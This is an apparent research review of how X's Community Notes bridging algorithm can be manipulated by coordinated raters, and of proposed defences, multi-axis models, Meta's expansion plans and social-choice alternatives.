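In the cost model, the number of attacker accounts (n_a) rises from 1 to 100, which raises their monthly cost from $30 to $3,000. Even 1,000 accounts would receive fewer than ten requests nearly half the time. The attacker would need almost 1,600 accounts for a 95% chance of receiving at least ten.

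The 1% is an illustration rather than X's actual sampling rate, and the calculation covers only getting ten ratings into the sample. The fake accounts would also have to outweigh the honest contributors X asked. If 1,000 of 100,000 active contributors were fake and everyone answered equally often, only about 1% of the requested ratings would be fake, which wouldn't change the score of a note with many requested ratings.

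A government might still find $3,000 cheap. Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, writes that X reported a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts in August 2026. There is no indication that any of them rated notes, and most would presumably have failed the entry requirements. But the bot farm's size suggests that large organisations can run far more than 1,000 accounts, so the filter works best with strict account checks.

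Its main practical weakness is a shortage of requested ratings. Laprevotte looked at 11,498 notes that X hadn't published but that an alternative scoring rule would have, and only 5.5% had enough requested ratings to be graded, versus 28.8% in a comparable group of 11,680 notes. With only a few requested ratings, the second score is largely noise, so X must either wait for more or risk blocking a good note by chance. Asking more people would help, but contributors have limited patience and notes already tend to arrive late.

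### What the simulation leaves out

In the simulation, only the attacker added ratings. On the live system, a note that gains "Helpful" status attracts attention and more ratings, including some from people who think it is wrong.

In the earlier example, a note at 0.35 with 30 ratings needs eight fake ones, which bring it to 0.403. One honest "Not Helpful" rating then lowers it to 0.387, below even the 0.39 that some displayed notes need to keep their status. For the note to withstand ten such ratings, the attacker would need 33 fake ratings instead of eight. X also holds a note back for at least half an hour before displaying it, so some objections could arrive before the public sees it. However, an attacker who wants to influence the first few hours of a news story may not care if the note disappears the next day.

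Selvam and colleagues also attacked only the core model. X's other safeguards, including the checks for correlated raters and the tags that raters use to report errors, would all have made the attack harder. The researchers didn't measure by how much, and they give no results for the new filter in live use. X has deployed the filter for a convincing reason, but there is no published evidence of how many attacks it stops or how many good notes it blocks.

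Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. Adding the best rating one at a time doesn't always find the smallest set of ratings that works. The fake accounts also all had average leniency, though harsher rating histories would have given them more influence. To test whether the attack needed exact positions, the researchers moved each account up to 0.15 away from its target. In 99% of cases, the attack then needed at most one more rating.

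The paper discloses that four of its authors were employees of xAI, the company that runs X, and that the lead author had been an intern on the Community Notes team. These ties are some reason for caution about the defences, since the authors were claiming to have improved their own product. They are less reason to doubt the vulnerability, which was embarrassing for X and which Laprevotte's results broadly support.

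### Whether open code and data help attackers or defenders more

An attacker can use X's public code and ratings to run the algorithm independently and see where it places each account. Selvam and colleagues accept that X can't do much to raise c_m without giving up some of this openness. X's terms forbid using the data for manipulation, but they are unlikely to deter someone willing to run fake accounts.

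Keeping the algorithm secret would make attacks harder to plan, but probably not much more expensive, because phone numbers would cost the same. An attacker could still guess that accounts with opposite political habits would look diverse to the algorithm, and watch which notes appeared. They would need some spare accounts to allow for mistakes, and would find it harder to tell why an attempt had failed.

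Attackers benefit mostly from the ratings rather than the code, because the ratings reveal where the model places particular accounts. X could publish the ratings later or give them only to approved researchers. A longer delay would be a weak defence, because an account with a long history is unlikely to change position much in a month. The delay would also stop outsiders from investigating a suspected campaign during an election.

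Defenders have already gained a lot from the data. Selvam and colleagues used it to find and measure the weakness and to design a defence, which X deployed before they published. Laprevotte could then test similar attacks without working for X, and Indicator used public records to document the group that tried to protect Conservative tweets in Britain.

Meta told the Oversight Board in its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) that it had first built its system on X's open-source algorithm. The system now combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into a single score. Attackers can therefore learn about the general design from X's code, but outside researchers have no data to check whether Meta's version is safer than X's.

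The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* reached a similar conclusion about Twitter's system for recommending posts. It accepted that people might use published code to game the rankings, but didn't regard this as an argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and adjust their algorithms. It added that this was "easier said than done" after Twitter had let so many engineers go. Community Notes also needs staff who can respond to manipulation. In the known cases, openness has helped its defenders more than attackers, but only because someone at X acted on the researchers' findings. If X stopped maintaining the system, the published data would still show attackers its weaknesses.

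## How easily are good notes blocked, and can a better scoring rule prevent it?

Opponents can block a good note with a few ratings, because under bridging a small amount of disapproval from one camp can outweigh a lot of support. How often this happens on X is hard to tell, since nobody knows which unpublished notes deserved to appear. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues at Indiana University avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating notes whose quality they set themselves. They ran X's open-source code on the simulated ratings and counted the good notes it failed to publish.

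### Good notes can fail even when every rater is honest

The main simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.84 million ratings. The researchers copied the uneven spread of activity on X, so more than 99% of the possible ratings were missing. Each note had a true helpfulness and slant, and each rater had a true leniency and position. To decide how a rater responded to a note, the simulation added these up in the same way as X's model:

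*s* = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The rater almost always chose "Helpful" when *s* was well above 0.5 and "Not Helpful" when it was well below. The researchers tuned the simulation until about 60% of ratings were "Helpful" and 37% were "Not Helpful", similar to the proportions on X.

A note counted as truly helpful if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true slant was between −0.5 and 0.5, which are X's two main conditions. In a smaller test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm missed only 1.3% of the truly helpful notes, but 7% of the notes it published were not truly helpful.

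The algorithm did much worse with realistic gaps in the ratings. The paper's results section says that more than 40% of truly helpful notes went unpublished in every condition, but its discussion section gives 30–40% for the simplest condition, which had no polarisation and no hostile raters. By either figure, the algorithm missed a large share of good notes even without an attack.

The most likely reason is the penalty that holds down notes with few ratings. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, versus about 60 on X. If the code scaled the penalty by that average, as Laprevotte describes, each note started with about 14 "ghost ratings" instead of nine. A note with a mean residual of 0.60 would then need 28 ratings instead of 18 to reach 0.40. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the problem somewhat, but Laprevotte found many real notes stuck for the same reason.

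When some raters were much more lenient than others, over 80% of truly helpful notes went unpublished. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were not truly helpful. Both errors became less common when raters mostly rated notes that leaned towards the other side, and more common when they kept to those that leaned towards their own. It isn't clear which habit is more common on X. Contributors to the Birdwatch pilot tended to seek out the other side's posts, but notes on those posts often correct the posts, so they may appeal to the contributor's own side.

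### What "truly helpful" means in a simulation

The simulated raters strongly approved of even those notes at the 0.40 line. For a rater with average leniency, *s* would be 0.17 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.82, which makes a "Helpful" rating almost certain. Allowing for harsher raters, about 94% of honest ratings of such a note would be "Helpful". Most of the good notes that went unpublished therefore had too few ratings rather than too little approval.

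The simulation measures how well the algorithm detects broad approval when it exists, not whether notes are accurate. Under its definition, a false note that convinced people in both camps would count as truly helpful. An accurate note that one camp rejected might not, so leaving many of the notes about the Los Angeles election unpublished would probably not count as an error.

Some of the errors were also minor. With no hostile raters, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. The unpublished notes were about 53% more helpful than they should have been, so the more serious mistake was failing to publish helpful notes.

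### How many hostile raters it takes

The researchers then made some raters hostile. The first kind acted independently, rating most notes honestly but reversing their ratings of truly helpful notes, whichever side the notes favoured. When about 12% of raters consistently did this, no truly helpful notes were published, only unhelpful ones. When hostile raters reversed their ratings only about 70% of the time, the same result required more than 20% of raters to be hostile.

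The second kind attacked only truly helpful notes that leaned to one side. They began to have an effect when they made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they blocked all the notes they targeted. The algorithm still treated the other side's notes normally. This attack probably takes more raters because each misrates only about half as many notes.

The algorithm was easier to attack when raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as is often the case with real raters. Depending on the combination of polarisation and preference, attackers had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to block 90% of the notes they targeted. Attacks were also easier when raters mostly rated the other side's notes, even though this reduced errors among honest raters.

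These percentages don't show how many accounts a real attack would need, because the simulated hostile raters were scattered across thousands of notes, while a real group can all rate the same one. Twelve percent of X's 1.3 million contributors would be 156,000 people, but three may be enough to remove a typical published note. In the earlier example, three "Not Helpful" ratings would lower the note's score from 0.416 to 0.383, too low for X to keep displaying it.

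Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many published notes below the 0.40 threshold. Attackers might need even fewer ratings if they added negative tags. When a note collects many of these tags, such as "Sources not included or unreliable", X raises the threshold to 0.50, which a typical published note would not meet.

Laprevotte used a reconstruction of the core model to test how many accounts it takes to suppress a note. Five established accounts could suppress 66.4% of targeted notes, and ten could suppress 82.9%. Five new accounts with no rating history could suppress 48.4%, if the rater filter let their ratings count.

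### Why the rater filter stops working

In the Indiana simulation, X's rater filter kept a rater only if at least two thirds of their ratings matched the statuses the algorithm gave the notes. It removed nearly all the hostile raters when they were few, but almost none once the first kind of hostile rater passed about 12%.

The filter fails because it judges raters by results that they have helped to produce. Suppose a hostile rater marks 30 notes "Not Helpful" when half of them are truly helpful. If the algorithm gets all 30 right, the hostile rater matches only 15 and the filter removes them. If hostile ratings turn six of the good notes into "Not Helpful" ones, the hostile rater matches 21 of 30, or 70%, and stays. If they turn 11, an honest rater of the same notes matches only 19 of 30, or 63%, and is removed. In the one-sided attacks, most of the raters the filter removed were honest,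 even at attack levels where it still caught many hostile ones.

Hostile raters on X may be able to avoid this test. According to X's 2024 documentation, a rating normally counts towards a contributor's record only if they gave it before the note first received a status other than "Needs More Ratings". If a group keeps a note from ever getting another status, blocking it should not damage anyone's record. Someone can also wait until a note is displayed and then rate it "Not Helpful". That rating has its full effect on the note, but it counts towards the person's record only if the note later switches from "Helpful" to "Not Helpful", in which case it counts as correct.

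But a better filter might not be enough. When the researchers turned the filter off, the results were much the same, so its failure can't be the main cause of the collapse. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that hostile raters change the axis itself. Once there are enough of them, the largest disagreement in the data may be between hostile and honest raters, not between the two camps. The model would then treat a good note as one that appeals only to the honest side. This would fit the researchers' finding that the model's estimates of how slanted notes were became much less accurate above a certain share of hostile raters. Alexander Stewart, one of the researchers, told Indicator that X's algorithm is "bad at inferring people's bias".

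### What the simulation left out

The simulation used only the core model from X's system and three of the rules that give notes a status, according to osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, the guide to the project's code. The simulated notes had no text or tags, so the researchers turned off the parts that use topics or reports of harassment. They also turned off the check for contributors who select similar posts, the check for careless ratings and the model that predicts whether a note will lose its status.

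The check for similar post selection might have helped by exposing hostile raters who kept choosing the same targets. But several of X's other safeguards can only stop a note from appearing. Population-sample filtering, for example, can't publish a note that randomly chosen contributors like but volunteers reject. The required minimum of "Helpful" ratings from each side gives opponents another way to block a note. The full system may therefore be much better than the core model at preventing promotion without being much better at preventing suppression.

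### Giving better raters more influence

Goyal and colleagues propose quality-sensitive matrix factorization, which gives each rater a weight, ρ_u:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

X's model in effect gives every rater a weight, ρ_u, of 1. The new model gives more weight to people whose ratings closely follow notes' bridging scores, after allowing for their leniency and position. It gives little weight to people who vote purely on party lines or rate every note "Helpful". A penalty keeps each rater's weight near 1 until there is enough evidence to change it.

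The model learns the weights and the bridging scores together. With slant held fixed, a note's score is

i_n = Σ ρ_u d_un / (Σ ρ_u² + λ)

where d_un is what remains of a rating after subtracting μ, leniency and shared position, and λ is the penalty.

Suppose ten honest raters like a note, each with a remainder of 0.6, and five hostile raters reject it, each with a remainder of −0.4. If everyone's weight is 1 and the penalty is negligible, the note scores 4/15, or 0.27. If the hostile raters' weights fall to 0.5, it scores 5/11.25, or 0.44, which is high enough for it to be displayed.

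Goyal and colleagues also considered giving more influence to raters whose ratings are easy to predict, a standard statistical method for combining measurements of different quality. The method is a poor fit for Community Notes, where it gave the most influence to raters at the extremes because strong partisans are very predictable.

They tested their own method on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most weights were modest, with a median of 1.01, and only 1% of raters had weights below 0.48. To check whether the weights measured a real trait, the researchers split each rater's history in two and compared a similar measure across the halves. The correlation was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, so the weights are much less reliable for occasional raters.

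The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the old one to reach the same accuracy. This could help good notes that fail only because they have too few ratings. But the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each model's early scores with its own later ones, so a model whose scores quickly stabilized at wrong values would also have done well. They also tested only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, while many blocked notes get far fewer.

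The researchers tested the model on artificial ratings, for which they knew the right answers. When 30% of the raters were bad, the new model's mean squared error was about a quarter lower than the old one's. The test favoured the new model because the researchers gave the bad raters a true weight of zero, which is the kind of difference the model is designed to detect.

### How much the weights help against an attack

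Goyal and colleagues also added hostile ratings to the real data. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real raters, each from one side of the political axis, and had each group give the lowest rating to well-liked notes from the other side. All the attackers had made at least 50 past ratings, and all the targeted notes had received at least 200.

| Raters in each group | Reduction in squared displacement |
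|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 40 | 39% |
| 80 | 31% |

Displacement is how far the attack moved a note's score. The researchers squared it before averaging, which makes the improvement look larger. A 39% reduction in squared displacement means that scores typically moved about 22% less, and an 8% reduction means about 4% less. The paper doesn't report how many notes would have stopped appearing on X.

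The method helped least against the smallest groups, which are probably the most realistic. Each member of these groups added only about ten hostile ratings to a history of at least 50, which probably didn't lower their weight much. Members of larger groups each added more hostile ratings, which gave the model more evidence against them.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the weights by rating many notes honestly to build up influence, then using it on a few targets. If the five hostile raters in the earlier example had weights of 1.2, the note would score 0.21, compared with 0.27 when everyone counts equally. About one in ten raters in the real data had a weight that high.

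The fake accounts that Selvam and colleagues simulated might not even need this extra preparation. They placed each account at a chosen position by having it rate notes as X's model predicted a real person there would. Those predictions include each note's bridging score, so the account's ratings would follow note quality and should earn it a weight of about 1. Goyal and colleagues tested only attempts to suppress notes, so it is unknown whether their method makes it harder to fabricate agreement.

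A large group could also change the scores the model uses to judge everyone's ratings. X's rater filter has the same weakness, although a weight that changes gradually should be less fragile than a rule that keeps or removes people. A stricter version of the model could start new raters with a weight near zero and make them earn influence. Goyal and colleagues expect this to make the model harder to manipulate but slower to score new notes.

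### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte would leave X's model in place and add a second way for a note to be published. The new rule compares the ratings behind a note with those behind notes that X has already published. It uses four kinds of evidence, measured separately for raters on each side of the axis:

- how much support the note has, allowing for each rater's leniency
- how much opposition it has, measured in the same way
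- how many people have rated it
- how many of those people are far from the centre, with a position of at least 0.35 in either direction

A note beats an earlier one if it does at least as well on all eight measures, with no more opposition on either side. In this invented example, each cell gives the figures for the two sides of the axis.

| Evidence | Published note | Candidate A | Candidate B |
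|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 3.0 and 2.0 | 3.4 and 2.3 | 9.0 and 1.8 |
| Opposition | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Ratings | 10 and 8 | 12 and 8 | 26 and 9 |
| Raters far from the centre | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 8 and 2 |

Candidate A beats the published note. Candidate B does not, because it falls short on the second side despite having much more total support. The rule therefore keeps the bridging requirement without using the candidate's own bridging score or slant.

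In the main version, a candidate note has to beat at least five published notes, and no note that X has rated "Not Helpful" may beat it. The candidate also needs total support of at least 3.0, or about eight typical ratings. It must still meet all these conditions after the rule adds one imaginary opposing rating, at the maximum weight, to either side.

### What the rule guarantees

Laprevotte proves that a supporting rating can never cause the precedent rule to reject a note it would otherwise publish, because the rule adds up support. X's core model lacks this property because it averages ratings. The precedent rule also removes the advantage that a supporter can sometimes gain under X's model by rating a note "Not Helpful".

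The guarantee doesn't extend to opponents. An opposing rating increases the opposition to a note, but it also increases its number of ratings. Suppose a note comfortably meets every condition except that it has seven ratings from one side and needs eight. A "Not Helpful" rating from that side could get the note published, so an opponent there would do better not to rate it.

The proof also assumes that raters' leniency, their positions and the set of past notes stay fixed, and that nobody withdraws or revises a rating. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who builds up accounts on both sides before X calculates their positions. The precedent rule takes those positions from the existing model, so fake agreement can distort its results too.

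Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, using older notes as precedents. The rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. Adding these to the notes X published would increase the total by 39%. When both systems published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner.

The extra notes were fairly good. Of their population-sampled ratings that were either "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", 85.8% were "Helpful", compared with 90.8% for all of X's published notes and 86.5% for notes that X published but the rule did not. The rule's additions were therefore about as popular as the more contested notes that X already displays.

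Lowering X's threshold gave worse results than the precedent rule, though it would be easier. With the threshold at 0.31, the core model added about as many notes as the precedent rule. The notes added only by the precedent rule had a "Helpful" share 3.4 percentage points higher than those added only by the core model.

### Suppression becomes harder but promotion becomes easier

Adding the precedent rule to X's model cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. The rule gives notes a second way to be published, so an attacker has to block both ways to suppress a note but needs only one of them to promote it.

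The rule is most useful against a lone opponent. Ten accounts could still suppress 78.7% of their targets, compared with 82.9% under X's core model, and their success rate at promoting notes rose from 18.3% to 48.0%. The test probably overstates the new rule's disadvantage, because Laprevotte gave the attackers the greatest possible influence under that rule but not under X's model. The test also left out X's other defences, which could stop some of the promoted notes.

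As a compromise, Laprevotte proposes requiring that a note still qualify after losing one strong supporting rating. One account could then suppress 8.3% of its targets and promote only 0.2%, the same promotion rate as under X's model. This version is clearly better than the core model against a single hostile contributor, but five accounts could still promote notes more easily than under the core model, succeeding with 11.9% of their targets. It would also publish only 19,927 extra notes instead of 35,945, and most of the gain in speed would disappear.

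A platform's choice depends on which mistake it considers worse and how large a group it expects to face. X's designers originally preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones, and the plain precedent rule would reverse some of that caution. The version with the extra requirement keeps more of that caution and protects against the easiest kind of suppression, in which one person votes down a correction. It would do little against a group like the five accounts that defended Conservative tweets in Britain, since five accounts could still suppress 55.9% of their targets.

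The table lists the results for each rule, but only the three rows marked "Yes" are directly comparable, because Laprevotte tested those rules on the same kinds of targets with the same numbers of established accounts. Each of those rows gives the share of targets that one, five and ten accounts could change.

| Rule and test | Suppression | Promotion | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's core model (Laprevotte) | 24.4%, 66.4%, 82.9% | 0.2%, 4.0%, 18.3% | Yes |
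| Core model plus precedent rule (Laprevotte) | 5.6%, 52.5%, 78.7% | 2.7%, 17.7%, 48.0% | Yes |
| The same, with the extra support requirement (Laprevotte) | 8.3%, 55.9%, 79.5% | 0.2%, 11.9%, 43.5% | Yes |
| X's core model (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*) | All targeted notes, once about 20% of raters are hostile | Not tested | No: counts hostile raters as a share of all raters |
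| X's core model (Selvam and colleagues) | Many notes, with a handful of ratings | 27.2% of notes below 0.40, with fewer than ten ratings | No: different notes and method |
| Quality-sensitive matrix factorization (Goyal and colleagues) | Squared displacement 8–39% lower than with equal weights | Not tested | No: measures movement in scores, not changes in status |

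## Which divisions get bridged, and what protects everyone else?

A bridging rule requires agreement only across the divisions it detects. Community Notes detects one, the axis that best explains who agrees with whom. Raters on both sides of that axis can outvote a group that differs from them in some other way.

Suppose 100 people rate a false note about a religious minority. Sixteen of them belong to the minority and reject the note, and the other 84 find it helpful. Half of each group is on the political left and half on the right, so the note has no slant. With average leniency, its bridging score is

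(0.84 − 0.34) × 100/109 = 0.46

The 0.34 is the baseline for an average rater, and the fraction reflects the penalty. The note passes unless one of X's other checks stops it. If the model had a second axis that placed the minority at 0.5 and everyone else at −0.5, the score would fall to 0.17.

When a note splits raters along a division that the axis misses, the rule works like a supermajority vote. A note with many ratings needs about 74% support, so a group of less than about a quarter of the raters can't block a note aimed at it.

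### The case for a single axis

X uses one axis "to avoid overfitting", according to its documentation. Extra axes might fit chance patterns in sparse data, but X expects to add more as the data grow. One axis also suits the United States, where party politics dominates. There are two more reasons to be cautious about adding axes. Selvam and colleagues worry about bridging differences in tone or humour, and each new axis would let more groups block a note.

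In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested the overfitting argument on X's public data. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest with different numbers of axes, and measured how well each version predicted the hidden ratings.

| Number of axes | Prediction error | Reduction from adding the last axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | – |
| 1 | 0.309 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 6% |
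| 3 | 0.289 | 0.3% |

An axis that only fitted noise would not have improved the predictions, so the data now seem to support a second axis but provide little support for a third.

Notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. To check that the axis reflected more than those two topics, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings on these two. Positions on the second axis improved the predictions more than positions on the first. This is good evidence of a second viewpoint that carries over between topics, but weaker evidence that the viewpoint is institutional trust, because the second axis estimated from the eight topics matched the original only loosely.

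The second division already affects what X publishes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided them least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The divisive notes had low bridging scores whether the model used one axis or two, so adding an axis without changing the rule would not get them published. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether to require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the current rule, or to accept agreement across either, which would be looser.

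This result fits the 74% calculation. When an undetected division splits raters fairly evenly, neither side has enough support to publish its notes. A second axis would add the most protection where the division is uneven, as in the example of the religious minority.

### Divisions outside the United States

The main political division varies by country. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and placed them on five dimensions of political opinion. European countries divided most often over social liberalism, Latin American countries over left-right economics, sub-Saharan African countries over hostility to elites, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa over commitment to democracy.

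A model that learns its axis from ratings doesn't need anyone to specify a country's divisions in advance, and could find a different axis in each country. But it finds whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that matters most in the country. A technical expert who advised the Oversight Board gave the example of a country with a strong liberal-conservative divide whose contributors mostly disagree about memes or a football star. The algorithm would then reward agreement between opposing football fans rather than between liberals and conservatives.

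The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026, responds to Meta's question about which countries to leave out when expanding its notes programme beyond the United States. The Board's main concern about the algorithm is that two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and that this prejudice could become the "bridge" that gets a harmful note published. The risk grows if the minority has poor internet access or if few of its members contribute.

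The Board cites evidence from a consortium of South Asian organisations about notes on X in India, where political divisions involve ethnicity, religion, language and caste. It concedes that this evidence is limited and hard to generalise from, but considers the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate. It also had no detailed data on how Meta's programme performs, so it relied largely on research about X. Its opinion is therefore more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how often they occur.

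Its recommendations depend on the kind of risk:

- Meta should use "extreme caution" in countries where the divisions that drive violence don't fit one axis, starting with places similar to those it has already tested.
- It should initially leave out countries with a history of large, organised disinformation networks, because the system assumes that raters are independent and act in good faith.
- It should not introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict.
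- It should wait where it can't support the languages people use.

The Board also reports that experts on bridging see no technical barrier to the algorithm using several axes. This would help only if the relevant division showed up in the ratings. The model still couldn't detect a minority with hardly any contributors, and disinformation networks could still place accounts on every side.

Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated on 5 June, lists the company's response as "implementing in part". Meta said it would consider the Board's criteria, might develop a risk matrix for choosing countries, and would report to the Board as the programme expanded. It did not commit to using several axes or to leaving out any particular country. Meta had earlier told the Board that it would test how the algorithm worked locally before each launch, and that it had not yet detected coordinated gaming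 of the programme.

Meta has since begun testing in Latin America. A single axis may work better there than in some other regions, if contributors there also divide over left-right economics. But none of the five dimensions in *What Societies Are Polarized About* measures ethnic or linguistic conflict, so the surveys can't rule out the kind of division that worried the Board.

### Agreement is not truth

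Even if the model detected every important division, agreement across them would not make a note true. Bridging filters out mistakes that only one camp makes. Suppose each of two camps accepts 20% of false notes. Requiring both to agree lets through only 4% of false notes if the camps' mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they make the same mistakes.

The opposite error is to reject an accurate note because one camp dislikes it. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. On 74% of those posts, the notes never appeared. It also cites research on five prominent accounts that spread false information during the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in Britain. Only one of their 1,060 posts at the height of the riots received a note. The second figure doesn't show that bridging was at fault, since contributors may not have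 proposed notes on most of those posts.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* reports that some researchers think bridging can't moderate the most polarised content, "perhaps even by design". The notes that do appear are often on easier subjects. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue told the Board that about half of them were on "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle. Andreou and Sirivianos also found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration.

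Defenders reply that a high threshold is necessary to produce notes that people across the spectrum will accept. Some experts told the Board that the algorithm was only ever meant to find limited areas of agreement.

Some evidence suggests that bridging improved the notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compared notes from before and after Twitter replaced its 84% rule in early 2022. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8. With so few notes, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if nothing had changed. Contributors also became less neatly divided into two opposing groups, although they rated each other more negatively. The programme was growing during the same months, so the new rule may not have caused either change.

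The defenders' argument is strongest for readers who have already taken a side, because they are most likely to dismiss a note as biased. It is weaker for readers who are undecided about a false claim and might believe an accurate correction that one camp rejects.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) wants Meta to combine notes with professional fact-checking and put accuracy first. Fact-checkers have an interest in the outcome, since Meta pays for their work outside the United States. Still, their proposal addresses a real limitation, because ratings alone can't distinguish a truth that one camp rejects from a merely partisan claim. The Board made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep professional fact-checking, although many of the people it consulted also wanted notes to supplement it rather than replace it. But if fact-checkers could publish notes without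 bridging, some readers would again see them as favoring one side, which is the problem Community Notes was meant to solve.

### Counting every division

Social choice theory offers ways to protect groups without first deciding which division matters. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair and colleagues let every statement define a division of its own, between the people who approve of it and the people who don't. To score a statement *x*, their method measures its support on both sides of each division and averages the results:

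score(*x*) = average over statements *y* of *b*(a₁, a₂; w)

Here a₁ is the share of *y*'s approvers who also approve of *x*, a₂ is the share of all other voters who approve of *x*, and w is the share of all voters who approve of *y*. The function *b* combines a₁ and a₂ into one number.

Blair and colleagues prove that a score must have this form if it meets three conditions. The score must not depend on voters' identities, and duplicating every voter must leave it unchanged. The third condition, which is more restrictive, is that if the statements come in two batches, the overall score must be the average of the two batches' scores, weighted by the number of statements in each.

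These conditions leave *b* open, and the choice depends on what counts as broad support. Polis's product of approval rates is highest, for a given number of supporters, when equal numbers come from each group. The max-min rule is highest when each group approves at the same rate. Following the first idea leads to the pairwise score that Blair and colleagues propose as a replacement for Polis's. The second leads to a family of averages:

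*b* = (w · a₁^p + (1 − w) · a₂^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

Lowering p gives more weight to the less supportive side. If two sides of equal size approve at rates of 90% and 30%, the result is 60% when p is 1, which is ordinary approval. It is 45% when p is −1, and it approaches 30%, the lower of the two rates, as p goes to negative infinity.

The choice of score can change which statement ranks first. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the top statement by the pairwise score was that the policy was a good but imperfect start on inequality, which had 72% approval. Ranking by the lower of the two rates put first a statement that businesses shouldn't pay less than a livable wage, with 63%. The top statement by Polis's own score was a worry about customers facing higher prices, with 59%. There is no independent way to tell which of these best bridges the participants.

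Averaging over every division also gives a small minority little protection. Suppose 90% of people approve of a statement and the other 10% reject it. Everyone has also voted on 50 other statements. One of these separates the minority from everyone else, and the other 49 split the minority and the majority in the same proportions. If the score on each division is the lower of the two sides' approval rates, the statement scores zero on the division that separates the minority and 90% on the other 49, for an average of 88%. Blair and colleagues suggest giving more weight to substantive statements, as judged by moderators or a language model. That could help the minority, but only if the judge recognised the importance of the statement that separates it from everyone else.

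Incomplete votes are less of a problem than the paper's guarantee implies. The proof requires a very large number of participants, although that number grows only slowly with the number of statements. For 50 statements, each seen by 15% of participants, keeping the error in a pairwise score below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 1.8 billion people. This is a worst-case figure, and in tests with deleted votes the new scores were much more stable than Polis's.

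### A veto in proportion to size

A different approach is to give every possible group of voters some power, whether or not an algorithm has detected it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, adapt an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981, the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of alternatives:

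share of alternatives they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of voters + ε

Ignoring a small tolerance ε, a coalition of 30% of participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to that statement. A coalition of 10% must agree on more than 90% of the alternatives. The proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

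Chooi and colleagues prove that the core is never empty when ε is above zero, so there is always a statement to choose. It may be a statement nobody likes much, because the guarantee is only relative to the available alternatives.

The veto protects minorities only when there are many alternatives, which also limits what the method could do for Community Notes, where the only options are showing a note and not showing it. If each counts as half of the alternatives, blocking one takes more than 50% of the voters, which is majority rule.

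The question of which divisions to bridge arises in the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. A language model writes 16 draft group statements based on participants' opinions, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks one. The system repeats this to produce four finalists. The participants rank the finalists, and the Schulze rule picks the winner.

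The Schulze rule compares statements in pairs. If one statement beats each of the others by a majority, it wins, however strongly the minority objects. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it. Under the proportional veto, any group of more than 1% of voters that prefers all 99 neutral statements to the insult can block it.

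Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, and that groups using the system moved towards a common position. Chooi and colleagues object that this influence was an average across experiments, with no guarantee for a particular group.

### What the guarantee costs

To find an acceptable statement, Chooi and colleagues collect a large sample of statements, pick a voter at random, and remove the statement that voter likes least. They repeat this with more random voters until one statement is left.

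With ε at 0.1 and a 90% chance of success, Chooi and colleagues' formula requires about 10,200 statements and nearly as many vetoes. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number of statements to about 45,500. This number doesn't depend on population size, so a country needs no more statements than a city. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, because the number of queries must grow with 1/ε². About two dozen statements would probably include an acceptable one, but identifying it is much harder.

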